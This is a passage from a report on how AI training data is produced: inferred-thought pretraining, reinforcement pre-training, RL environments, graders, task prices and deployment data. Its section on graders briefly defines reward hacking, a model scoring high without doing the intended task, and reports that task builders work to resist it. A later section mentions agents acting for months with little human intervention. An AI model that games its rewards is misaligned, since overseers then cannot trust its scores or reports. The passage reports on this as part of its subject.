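| Paraphrases of the original text | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The run on new text did far worse than the run with latent thoughts, although it had almost 17 times as many different pages to learn from. Synthetic rewriting accounts for part of the difference. Plain paraphrases were about as useful as the new pages, and paraphrases with reasoning steps added eight points on MATH. Latent thoughts did better still, apparently because each one appeared next to the chunk it explained. When the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated chunks, the GSM8K score dropped from 33.6% to 20.2%, though MATH fell only to 22.4%.

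*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrasing general web text with inserting inferred reasoning into it. The study trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and measured the loss on ordinary web pages. With 32 paraphrases of each document, a model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much original text. Inserting 32 inferred thoughts into each document was equivalent to 1.80 times as much, and joining the 32 paraphrases into one long document, with the original at the end, was equivalent to 1.64 times as much. About half of the advantage of inserted thoughts over separate paraphrases may therefore come from keeping related text together, which requires no inferred reasoning.

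*Thinking Augmented Pre-training (2025)* uses a simpler method, in which an off-the-shelf model reads a whole document and writes one long train of thought about it. The paper reports better data efficiency in pre-training from scratch, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning.

### Doing without a stronger teacher

GPT-4o-mini has far more mathematical knowledge than TinyLlama, so its thoughts may have taught TinyLlama things that the web pages neither stated nor implied. If so, the experiment shows only that a weak model can learn from a strong one.

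The repetition in step 5 is meant to answer this. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini only to get started, on 240 million tokens. From then on the small model wrote its own thoughts, four candidates for each chunk, and each candidate received a weight:

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

The program then picks one candidate at random in proportion to the weights. A good thought makes the text likely, so p(X | Z) is high. But a thought that merely gives the text away would also make it likely, and the rest of the formula counts against such a thought. Suppose one candidate blurts out the coming sentence. It raises the probability of the text to 0.5, but it had a probability of 0.001 before the model saw the text and 0.1 afterwards, so its weight is 0.001 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.005. A second candidate works out a helpful step, with values of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.05, for a weight of 0.08. The program would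 choose the helpful step 94% of the time. (Real probabilities for whole paragraphs are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

In each round the team retrained the original TinyLlama on the same 1.92 billion tokens of web pages with the newest thoughts. MATH scores rose through the third round, and after fine-tuning on practice problems they rose through the fourth. The models also outperformed one trained for the same number of tokens on the unmodified pages, although that comparison leaves out the compute needed to write the thoughts. Sampling more candidates per chunk also helped. Without fine-tuning, however, GSM8K scores fell from round to round, but they stayed above those of models trained on raw text. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at everyday language.

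Ishibashi and colleagues also avoided a larger teacher. They had the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B write hidden thoughts for 150,000 scientific texts and 150,000 excerpts from American court cases, then trained the base version on the texts with these thoughts included. Training on plain legal text raised the base model's score on the science questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 64.0% to 66.2%, while training on legal text with thoughts raised it to 68.3%. The extra two points probably reflect better reasoning, since court opinions are unlikely to teach much chemistry. However, the model that wrote the thoughts had already been through post-training and may have passed on reasoning skills it learned there.

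Throughout their experiments, Kim and colleagues used a generator stronger than the model they were training, and they tested whether this explained their gains. They made the trained model five times larger and kept the same generator. If the gains had come only from the generator passing on its own ability, the larger, more capable model should have gained less, but it gained more.

### Thinking Mid-training

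Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) put inferred thoughts into mid-training and added reinforcement learning in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. First, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, inserts thoughts into chunks of web and mathematical text wherever they seem to fit. A smaller model then trains on half of this text by next-token prediction, with the loss covering both the thoughts and the original words. For reinforcement learning, the small model reads the start of a chunk from the other half, writes its own thought, and continues the text. gpt-oss-120b compares this continuation with the real one and gives a reward of 1 if they match well enough and 0 if they don't.

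The researchers applied this to Llama-3-8B, then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Mid-training of Llama-3-8B | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Raw text, 10.5 billion tokens | 10.0% | 16.5% |
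| Text with thoughts, 10.5 billion tokens | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Text with thoughts, then reinforcement learning, 11 billion tokens | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training*, a short account of the project, leads with a 3.2-fold improvement, from 12.0% to 38.4%. The final score is 2.3 times the score from training on raw text, which is the fairer comparison. Most of the gain came from text annotated by gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning on continuations added almost 12 points at first but less than 4 after post-training, which evidently taught some of the same things. Llama's starting score on GSM8K was only 1.2%, so part of the improvement may be the model learning to present an answer in the expected form.

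Tan and colleagues also varied the amount of reinforcement learning. After a shorter stage of training on thoughts, the final score was 33.5% with no reinforcement learning, and 36.6%, 36.9%, 35.7% and 37.9% with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 steps respectively. The first 1,000 steps raised the score more than training on another 2.7 billion tokens of annotated text, which brought it to 34.8%. But this comparison leaves out the compute needed to run a judge with 120 billion parameters.

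The method did much less for a model that could already reason. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0% on the same five tests before any of this training. Fine-tuning on text with thoughts cut its score to 42.9%, lower than the 47.4% it got after fine-tuning on raw text. Reinforcement learning then brought the score back up to 59.5%, half a point above where it started. A gain that small gives a developer whose corpus already includes many reasoning traces little reason to use the method.

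### Rewarding thoughts by what comes next

In reinforcement pre-training, a model generates reasoning before predicting the next piece of an ordinary document, and the document determines the reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, and *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's. These two methods and Meta's each use a different criterion for the reward.

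| Method | What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Dong and colleagues) | A thought and a guess at the next token or tokens | 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, otherwise 0 |
| NVIDIA (Hatamizadeh and colleagues) | A thought only | Log probability of the real next token with the thought, minus its log probability without the thought |
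| Meta (Tan and colleagues) | A thought and a longer continuation | 1 if a judge finds the continuation close enough to the real one, otherwise 0 |

In the example of the squares, Microsoft's method gives a reward of 1 for a guess of 324 and 0 for 323. NVIDIA's gives ln(0.90 / 0.02), or about +3.8, for the correct algebra, which raises the probability of 324 from 2% to 90%. A muddled thought that lowered the probability to 1% would get −0.7. Meta's judge could accept any sentence that reached the right number.

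Exact matching works well for numbers but less well for prose. Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence that begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with the word "size". A model whose reasoning leads to "magnitude" gets no reward, even though that word is equally correct. NVIDIA's reward would still give some credit if the model's reasoning had made "size" more likely.

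Microsoft started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. It trained the model on the text of 4,428 competition problems and their solutions, using a small model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict. Before this training, the model got 1.4% of the hardest tokens right when it thought before each prediction, compared with 20.4% when it predicted them directly. After training, it got 23.8% right with thinking. With further training on mathematics, it reached 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model. Because the model could already reason at the start, the experiment doesn't show whether this method could teach a base model to reason.

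Hatamizadeh and colleagues did start from base models. They compute the "without the thought" probability using a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. A comparison model that never changed would soon be too weak to give a useful baseline, and the researchers feared that one that always matched the current model would shrink the reward toward zero and encourage degenerate strategies. After 170 million tokens of this training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests. With the same compute, ordinary next-token training covered 6 billion tokens, and the model averaged 38.0%. This is good evidence that, at least for a small model, generating thoughts about a text can be a better use of compute than training on more text.

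Here too, the lead shrank after post-training. A 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scored 61.3% with the method and 42.8% without it before post-training, and 68.1% and 65.3% after identical post-training. NVIDIA also tested Microsoft's method on the small Qwen model, where it scored 35.7%, compared with 42.9% for NVIDIA's own method at equal compute. No other group has yet repeated that comparison, and NVIDIA had an obvious interest in the result.

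### What a guess can add

There is a standard objection to all of this from information theory. If a model works out a thought Z from a text X, then Z cannot contain more information about the world W than X did:

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X)

The data processing inequality means that processing a text can't add information about the world beyond what the text already contains. Rereading an analyst's report, for example, won't reveal next year's sales. A stronger generator can add knowledge from its own training data, but that knowledge also had to come from somewhere.

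Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that the inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer learns nothing from the algebra about the two squares, because 324 already follows from the problem. A model with a limited number of steps per token may need the algebra written out. Their measure, epiplexity, is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to it. Computation can increase this amount. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero started with little more than the rules, which already implied good play, and used computation to reach superhuman play without seeing a human game.

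So inferred reasoning can use compute to put the text in a form that is easier to learn from. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task. Experiments have to show whether inferred thoughts are useful, and the answer also depends on how well the real text filters out bad guesses.

This check is stronger when the model has to generate the thought before it sees the continuation, as in the reinforcement learning methods. A model that has already seen the continuation can leak the answer into the thought or reason backwards from it. Ishibashi and colleagues include a thought inferred from a court's decision to redact bidders' prices. It begins with the need to justify the redaction, followed by a search for a harm that disclosure would cause. A judge may have reasoned that way, but ideally would have identified the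 harm before deciding.

A thought can also pass the check and still be wrong. Another example concerns a short algebra lemma about a field F inside a larger field E, itself inside a larger field K. The published proof is only a remark that the result is immediate from the definitions. The inferred thought is an attempt to fill in the argument, but at one point it shows that a polynomial has coefficients in K when the proof needs them to be in E. Because the lemma that follows is true, nothing in the text reveals the error, and a model training on the passage learns the bad step along with the good ones.

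Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, try to limit the method to places where inference can work. Their system selects sentences that a model predicts poorly, then uses a second model to check whether the preceding text supports them. It drops sentences that are hard to predict only because they introduce an arbitrary name, date or outside fact. In one example, a passage moves from insulin and glucagon to metabolism in the liver, and an inserted note explains the connection. The system rejects notes that repeat or closely paraphrase the text that follows, and keeps a note only if it makes that text easier to predict.

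The researchers trained one 680-million-parameter model on the original corpus and another on the annotated one. The model trained on the annotated corpus scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, but 1.8 to 2.7 points lower on all three coding tests. The annotation had inserted English notes into the programs, and the model learned to mix explanations into its code. Each corpus had only one training run, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

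### Where there is nothing to infer from

Inferring the missing reasoning works best when the text narrows down most of what that reasoning could have been. Only a few short derivations lead from a difference of 35 to the number 324, and any of them would be worth learning. A finished Excel workbook narrows it down much less, because many different histories could have produced the same cells. A model can invent a plausible history, but the workbook doesn't contain enough information to check whether it is true.

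False starts are particularly hard to recover because every reward described above favours thoughts that make the actual text more likely. A proof's abandoned approaches seldom do, and a direct derivation will usually score better, so training rarely teaches a model to reconstruct the wrong turns it would need to recognise in its own work. The thoughts also explain only one chunk of text at a time. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this is "myopic" and may miss the planning behind a novel or a large codebase. That planning is close to what a model would need to learn for a week-long project.

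For some skills there is no text to start from. A radiologist may notice something in a scan that isn't in her report, and a machine operator who learned by feel how far to tighten a clamp may never have written about it.

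## The case for designing environments and their graders

A machine operator who can't explain how far to tighten a clamp can still tell a good part from a bad one. With a realistic simulation of the machine and her definition of a good part, a model could try different settings and learn from the results without anyone having to describe how the clamp should feel.

People who design environments for reinforcement learning rely on this difference. An environment is the software in which a model acts, including its tools, files and rules. A task is an instruction to carry out in that environment, together with a grader that scores each attempt. Experts no longer have to show how to do a job, but they must define what counts as done precisely enough for a program or another model to apply the definition thousands of times.

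### Practice in place of examples

The fullest statement of this view is *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), from Mechanize, a company that builds environments for AI developers. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil argue that contractors paid a few dollars an hour could teach early systems the basics by labelling data and writing simple examples. Models have since learned the basics but struggle with long jobs, such as managing a large software project or finding a fault in an intricate system. The Mechanize team wants models to learn these jobs by attempting them in software that responds to their actions. Unlike a fixed dataset, such an environment can keep providing new challenges as models improve.

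Proponents of designed environments consider variety as important as realism. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. Proponents attribute this difference mainly to training data, which is why they want thousands of environments rather than a few excellent ones. The comparison is loose, since the two systems also differed in design.

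The researcher Kevin Lu argued in July 2025 that reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks to match the text that the internet provided for pre-training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, cite Lu for the view that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate how large that supply would have to be, measuring tasks by the time a person would need to do them. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person 50,000 hours at five minutes each, or about six years without a break. Writing GPT-3's corpus of 300 billion tokens would take tens of thousands of years. They expect developers to need roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks for reinforcement learning to use as much compute as pre-training a leading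 model, which is about a thousand times what DeepSeek-R1 used for reinforcement learning. That is about as much work as went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. The estimate assumes that developers keep making the same number of attempts at each task, so it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

Barnett and colleagues propose to get many of these tasks from existing software, in what they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program, such as an encryption tool, and writes its own version. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match, so the original program serves as the answer key for a project that might take a person months. Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests still require a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that this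 training would teach a model to manage people or to plan in fields other than software.

A model practising in an environment takes its own wrong turns, gets an error message or a failed test, and has to recover. Expert solutions and inferred thoughts mostly lacked examples of this. Through practice, a model can learn to build a financial model in Excel even if no developer has recorded an analyst building one, provided that it sometimes succeeds and the grader can detect success.

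### Inside a coding task

Suppose a programmer once repaired an open-source billing program that charged some customers twice when a payment timed out. A builder can turn that repair into a task with these parts:

1. The repository state. The builder restores the program's files to the moment before the repair and installs the versions of other software that it needs. All of this goes into a container, a sealed copy of a working system that a developer can start thousands of times. The builder also removes later versions from the project's history, where a model could otherwise look up the answer.
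2. The allowed actions. The model can read and edit files, run commands and see the output.
3. The instruction. This is usually the original bug report, perhaps tidied up: some customers pay twice when the connection times out.
4. The hidden tests. Some of them fail at the start and should pass after a correct repair. Others pass at the start and should continue to pass, so that the model can't fix the double charge by disabling payments.
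5. The score. When the model stops, the grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.
6. The weight update. Say the model makes 64 attempts from the same starting point and 8 succeed. With the formula from *DeepSeekMath*, each success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The update then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

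The programmer who made the repair had already supplied most of the human judgment, in the bug report, the corrected code and the tests. This is largely why coding tasks are plentiful. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, automatically converts old repairs into tasks. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects. It keeps those that the project accepted and that describe the problem well enough, affect more than one file and add or modify tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. The system then runs the tests with and without the original repair. At least one test must fail without it, every failing test must pass with it, and nothing that worked before may break. Of the original changes, 21,336 meet all these conditions, fewer than one in twenty.

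A related collection, SWE-smith, gets more tasks by adding bugs to working code. A model might introduce a subtle error, or a program might reverse a condition. The bug is usable if it breaks at least one existing test. Kourabi and Patel expect that leading developers combine the two methods.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* puts more than 365,000 open coding, terminal and web-search tasks from 23 collections behind a common interface. SWE-smith contributes 83,519 of them, and Senior SWE-bench contributes 50. At $200 each, the low end of what developers pay for a new task, 365,000 tasks would cost $73 million. Developers can download these tasks for free but still buy others, so they evidently need something more specific than coding tasks in general.

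### A replica of office software

An office worker's spreadsheet doesn't come with a bug report or tests, so builders have to construct much more. For an Excel replica, engineers write a working spreadsheet program, fill it with believable data and give the model a way to operate it. Kourabi and Patel describe one such tool, from the company HUD, which puts the software in a container and adds a layer that turns the model's commands, such as a click at a certain point, into actions and returns the result. An instruction might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution.

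The finished replica can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often holds only one, because preparing another repository costs comparatively little.

Real websites would be awkward for this kind of practice. A model that tried 64 times to book the same flat could make 64 bookings, and prices might change between attempts. Some site owners also keep agents out. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the search company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Other companies cooperate with AI developers, and they know the quirks of their products better than any outsider.

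Builders can combine several replicas to make a task more realistic. In an environment with a code editor, a browser and a copy of the messaging service Slack, a simulated colleague can ask for a different feature when the model is halfway through. According to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with large codebases, system logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads, and had raised $40 million for this work by July 2026.

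But lifelike software is of little use without good tasks. Chakra's *rl environments are worthless*, a vendor's essay, argues that a replica of the food-delivery site DoorDash has no value to a developer until someone adds realistic data and tasks worth practising. The wording of a task alone can greatly affect how often a model succeeds. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports results from Calendar Gym, in which a model schedules meetings without a full view of other people's calendars. Success was about 90% when the instruction gave each calendar's exact identifier and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language. Office workers rarely know such identifiers, so a builder who included them for convenience would remove much of the job's difficulty.

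### What a grader encodes

Graders differ mainly in how much of the human judgment people can settle in advance.

| Grader | How it scores an attempt | Human judgment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Compares the final answer with a stored one | That the question has one right answer, and what it is |
| Unit tests | Run the model's program and check its behaviour | Which behaviours matter enough to test |
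| Reference program | Compares outputs on the same inputs | That the original behaves correctly, and which inputs to try |
| Rubric with a judging model | Gives points for each criterion that the judge finds satisfied | Which qualities make the work good, and how much each one counts |

An exact answer is the easiest to check but covers the least. It can confirm that a model found the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a simulated booking site, but not how the model found it. Unit tests accept any program that behaves properly, which suits a job with many valid solutions. However, they give all those solutions the same score, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that some programs that pass a set of tests make better engineering trade-offs than others. Besiroglu and colleagues make a similar complaint about coding tools that developers rewarded mainly for passing simple tests. An infrastructure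 engineer also has to keep a system secure and keep it working when part of it fails, and a short test may not check for either.

They argue that a simple scoring script can't grade legal work, because a good lawyer has to build a convincing argument and put the facts in context. The usual solution is a rubric. For a memo, an attorney might assign 4 points for applying the right statute, 3 for stating the filing deadline correctly, 2 for answering the other side's best argument and 1 for a clear recommendation. A memo that misses only the deadline earns 7 out of 10, for a reward of 0.7. Unlike pass-or-fail grading, partial credit can give attempts different scores, and so provide training signal, even when none is good enough to send to a client.

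The attorney chooses the criteria, and a model grades each memo against them. A specific criterion, such as naming the correct date, requires little judgment from the model. If the criterion is that the memo be persuasive, the reward depends heavily on what the model rates as persuasive. Kourabi and Patel found that people still write most rubrics, although some companies have begun to generate them with models.

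A rubric can also fail to measure what a client wants to know. For a financial model, a grader can confirm that the balance sheet balances, and an expert can add rubric points for supporting the growth assumption with evidence from the company's accounts. Neither check establishes whether sales will grow by the assumed 4%, and next year's figures will arrive far too late to use in the training run.

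Partial credit can also misdirect training. In one environment that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, a model writes code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. The builders added a second model to judge the picture, but its scores gave the first model too little to learn from. Judges seem to help only if their scores distinguish between weak attempts.

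Faults in the scoring software are easier to overlook. In a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code, the grader recorded a zero whenever it crashed or ran out of time. Suppose three paintings earn 0.6 and the grader crashes on a fourth, equally good one. The recorded zero gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so the model learns to avoid whatever it did in that painting. The developer fixed this by leaving such attempts out of the group. In the example, the three remaining scores are equal, so they cause no update.

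Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good task. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what the designer intended. One founder said that making a task resistant to it takes many rounds of revision.

### What environments and tasks cost

The interviews also provide the best public prices, from around the beginning of 2026.

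| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A replica of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Kourabi and Patel put the price of a simple website replica at $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT Agent. Three hundred would cost $6 million, a small sum for a company of that size. The tasks can cost more than the software they run in. For example, two hundred tasks at $1,000 each would add $200,000 to the price of one website.

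Mechanize argues that developers should pay more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the compute that a single task consumes over its life:

- An attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and at $15 per million tokens it costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
- The developer uses the task in five training runs, for a total of $2,400.

The $15 was what xAI then charged for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues used this price because a developer that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell output from them. They reached 500,000 tokens by projecting growth a year ahead. Attempts at the time used about 100,000 tokens, which gives a cost of $480 over five runs, so they considered it inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

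Mechanize argues that compute and tasks complement each other, so saving $2,000 on a task makes little sense if a poor task then wastes $2,400 of compute. This is a good reason to avoid bad tasks, but it doesn't show that good ones must be expensive. An old bug fix with sound tests may cost very little to convert into a task. A developer can also try a new task eight times, for $60, and discard it if something looks wrong. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it gains if developers accept the argument. In the interviews, some months after the prediction, $2,000 was still the upper end of the usual range.

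Reports from late 2026 show much more money entering the trade, though few of them separate environments from other expert work. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to a report first published in The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June the company was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025.

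Mercor began as a recruiter and has moved toward selling training environments. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

Chinese developers buy from the same firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, again with no separate figure for environments. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of China's data companies, gives prices inside the country. Sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application. A step-by-step record of a whole piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). A recording of someone doing a job may therefore cost about as much as a task that lets a model practise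 it.

The clearest figure for environments alone dates from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI was forecast to spend on research compute in 2026. Even allowing for the difference between the two companies, environments are a small share of the cost of training, so price alone is unlikely to limit their use.

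### How hard a task should be

Even the most expensive task is useless if the model always fails it, since a group of identical scores causes no update. If the model's pass rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | Expected successes in 64 attempts | Chance that all 64 fail | Chance that all 128 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 73% | 53% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 53% | 28% |
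| 2% | 1.3 | 27% | 8% |
| 3% | 1.9 | 14% | 2% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4% | 0.1% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The table shows why the threshold is around there. At a 2% pass rate, all 64 attempts in a group fail about a quarter of the time, which leaves no training signal. Doubling the group size costs another $480 by Mechanize's estimate, and gives about one in five of all groups a success they would otherwise lack. At 0.5%, even a group of 128 attempts fails entirely more often than not.

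A pass rate of zero may mean that a task is very hard, or that it is impossible because a file is missing or a test is wrong. Running more attempts only partly helps to tell which, since a model with a true pass rate of 3% on a sound task still fails 64 times in a row about 14% of the time. One founder's remedy is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer. If that person succeeds, the task is possible and the developer can keep it for later.

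Some tasks that the model never solves are worth keeping. One interviewee suggested a mixture in which the model never solves some tasks, solves others 5% of the time, and others 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it becomes able to solve some of those it never solved before. This works only if the tasks share skills. A model that gets better at repairing billing software may become able to repair a harder payment system, but it probably won't start solving unrelated chemistry problems.

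Developers may discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The model will soon pass it nearly every time anyway, and the same compute could go to a task that it still mostly fails. The discarded task would still provide some signal, since the chance that all 64 attempts succeed at that rate is less than one in a billion. Measured by the spread of its scores, a task at 70% gives as much contrast as one at 30%.

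A task that is too hard to produce a reliable mixture of successes and failures can still be used for supervised fine-tuning. This needs only one good attempt, which the developer can add to the training data as a demonstration. Barber and Denain heard that companies trailing the leaders are especially inclined to do this, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

### Why good tasks remain scarce

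The 70% rule means that training uses up tasks. A spreadsheet replica may last through several generations of models, as Mechanize's comparison with games suggests, but each new generation passes more of the replica's original tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* observes that sets of hand-written tasks usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. Some developers hope that models can write the replacements, as in Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026). Until that works well, people have to write harder tasks, and fewer people can write or check them as the difficulty rises.

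Quality is the more immediate problem. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, was known as carefully checked. Huxiu reports that an audit of 138 of its tasks found substantive faults in 82 of them (59.4%), and that OpenAI stopped using the set. The rate may be lower among the tasks the audit didn't cover. Still, if a test rejects a correct repair, training makes that repair less likely, and a developer who looks only at the average score may never notice.

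A researcher at one AI company told Barber and Denain that copies of websites are useful in principle, but that builders often generate a buggy site with an AI tool and sell it, so many of the environments on offer are useless. If the "save" button in a copy works only on the second click, a model trained on it will learn to click twice.

Buyers have become more careful. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers now calculate the return on their purchases by training a model with and without a vendor's data and comparing the results, and they blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be poor. Huxiu also relays reports of experts putting their names on synthetic data. Comparing trained models is expensive, but it measures whether the data improves the model, which inspecting the tasks can't do.

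A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. A researcher described a shortage of people to oversee the contractors, who have to be motivated and kept from pasting in a chatbot's output. The founder of one company said its revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. More developers now do the work themselves, which lets them avoid paying the vendor's margin and keep their training plans private. Privacy is a real concern, as Meta suspended its work with Mercor in 2026 after a security breach.

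Good task designers also need an unusual combination of skills. They have to know the occupation, have enough experience with current models to guess where one will fail, and understand how people use the software. One researcher thought that a heavy user of coding agents might be better than an AI scientist at finding a model's limits. Auriel adds in *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality* that a designer should know how many people do the job, what fills their days and which parts of it are worth paying for. Otherwise a model may train on sound tasks with good rubrics and still become skilled at work that nobody needs. Whether skills learned in a replica carry over to the real software is a separate question.

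Besiroglu and colleagues think that such people should work full-time for months on the tasks for a single occupation, because a contractor who works for only a few hours never gains enough context. Most of the industry still depends on contractors, and Mercor pays them about two thirds of its revenue. Kourabi and Patel report that expert contracts typically last at least three months, but some are only part-time.

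## The case for learning from deployment

Advocates of training on deployment data, the records of a model's use, argue that some of the signal a model needs does not exist until people use it. If accountants already use a model, for example, the company behind it can see what they ask for, while someone designing accounting tasks would first have to find out what work accountants do. These users also bring their own files and deadlines, and they often notice when a result is wrong.

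### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, gave the broadest version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think imitating people has almost reached its limits in mathematics, coding and science, not least because existing text doesn't contain theorems or drugs that are yet to be discovered. They also expect any fixed method of generating synthetic data to fail before long, because the model will outgrow it. They want data that improves as the model does, and they argue that the model's own experience can provide it.

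Silver and Sutton's ideal system would operate in one continuous stream of events over months or years, rather than in separate conversations as a chatbot does. It would act through programs and instruments as well as dialogue, and it could find ways of reasoning that no person taught it. Most important for training, its rewards would come from measured consequences. Silver and Sutton call an expert's rating of a health assistant's advice a prejudgement, because nobody has yet followed the advice. A model trained on such ratings can't discover good advice that the expert fails to recognise. A grounded reward comes afterwards, from the user's resting heart rate or hours of sleep, or from exam results in the case of a language tutor. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than predicting its quality from the recipe.

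Any single measurement would make a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to combine several measurements based on the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's occasional reports of satisfaction would correct this network, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning. They concede that this does not guarantee a well-aligned system, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself for months.

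The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But people built that checker, and AlphaProof practised with it before anyone used AlphaProof for real work. The example supports learning by trial and error, which designed environments also provide. The case for deployment also needs a reason why those environments are not enough.

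Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue for learning from deployment in an interview on the podcast Training Data, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. If so, every simulator is a crude approximation, and a model has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had successfully trained mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and repairing it by hand, and he asked why the system could not make those repairs itself. He thereby concedes that simulation works when a company can afford the engineers, but for most jobs nobody will hire a team to maintain a simulator.

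### What only use reveals

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the argument to language models in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). By his account, developers are currently betting that a model that practises enough tasks in enough environments will become a general problem-solver, able to pick up any job within a session. Patel doubts that practice in a data centre will prepare a model for every job. A model can attempt a coding task a thousand times from the same starting point, but a lawsuit or an election campaign happens once, and the result may take months.

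He also argues that the most valuable information comes out only when a model is in use, including how the organisations using it work, what they want from it and which mistakes it makes there. A company's staff may know, for example, that one sales spreadsheet leaves out returns and that a certain supplier always invoices late. An environment builder could invent such facts but would not know the real ones. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but has never been allowed an internship.

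He estimates that leading developers spend 30 to 50% of their compute on serving users, and he calls it a waste that this work does not improve the model. "Waste" is too strong, since customers pay for the work and their payments fund training. Still, records of this work already exist, whereas developers have to pay for new tasks.

### The signals that users leave

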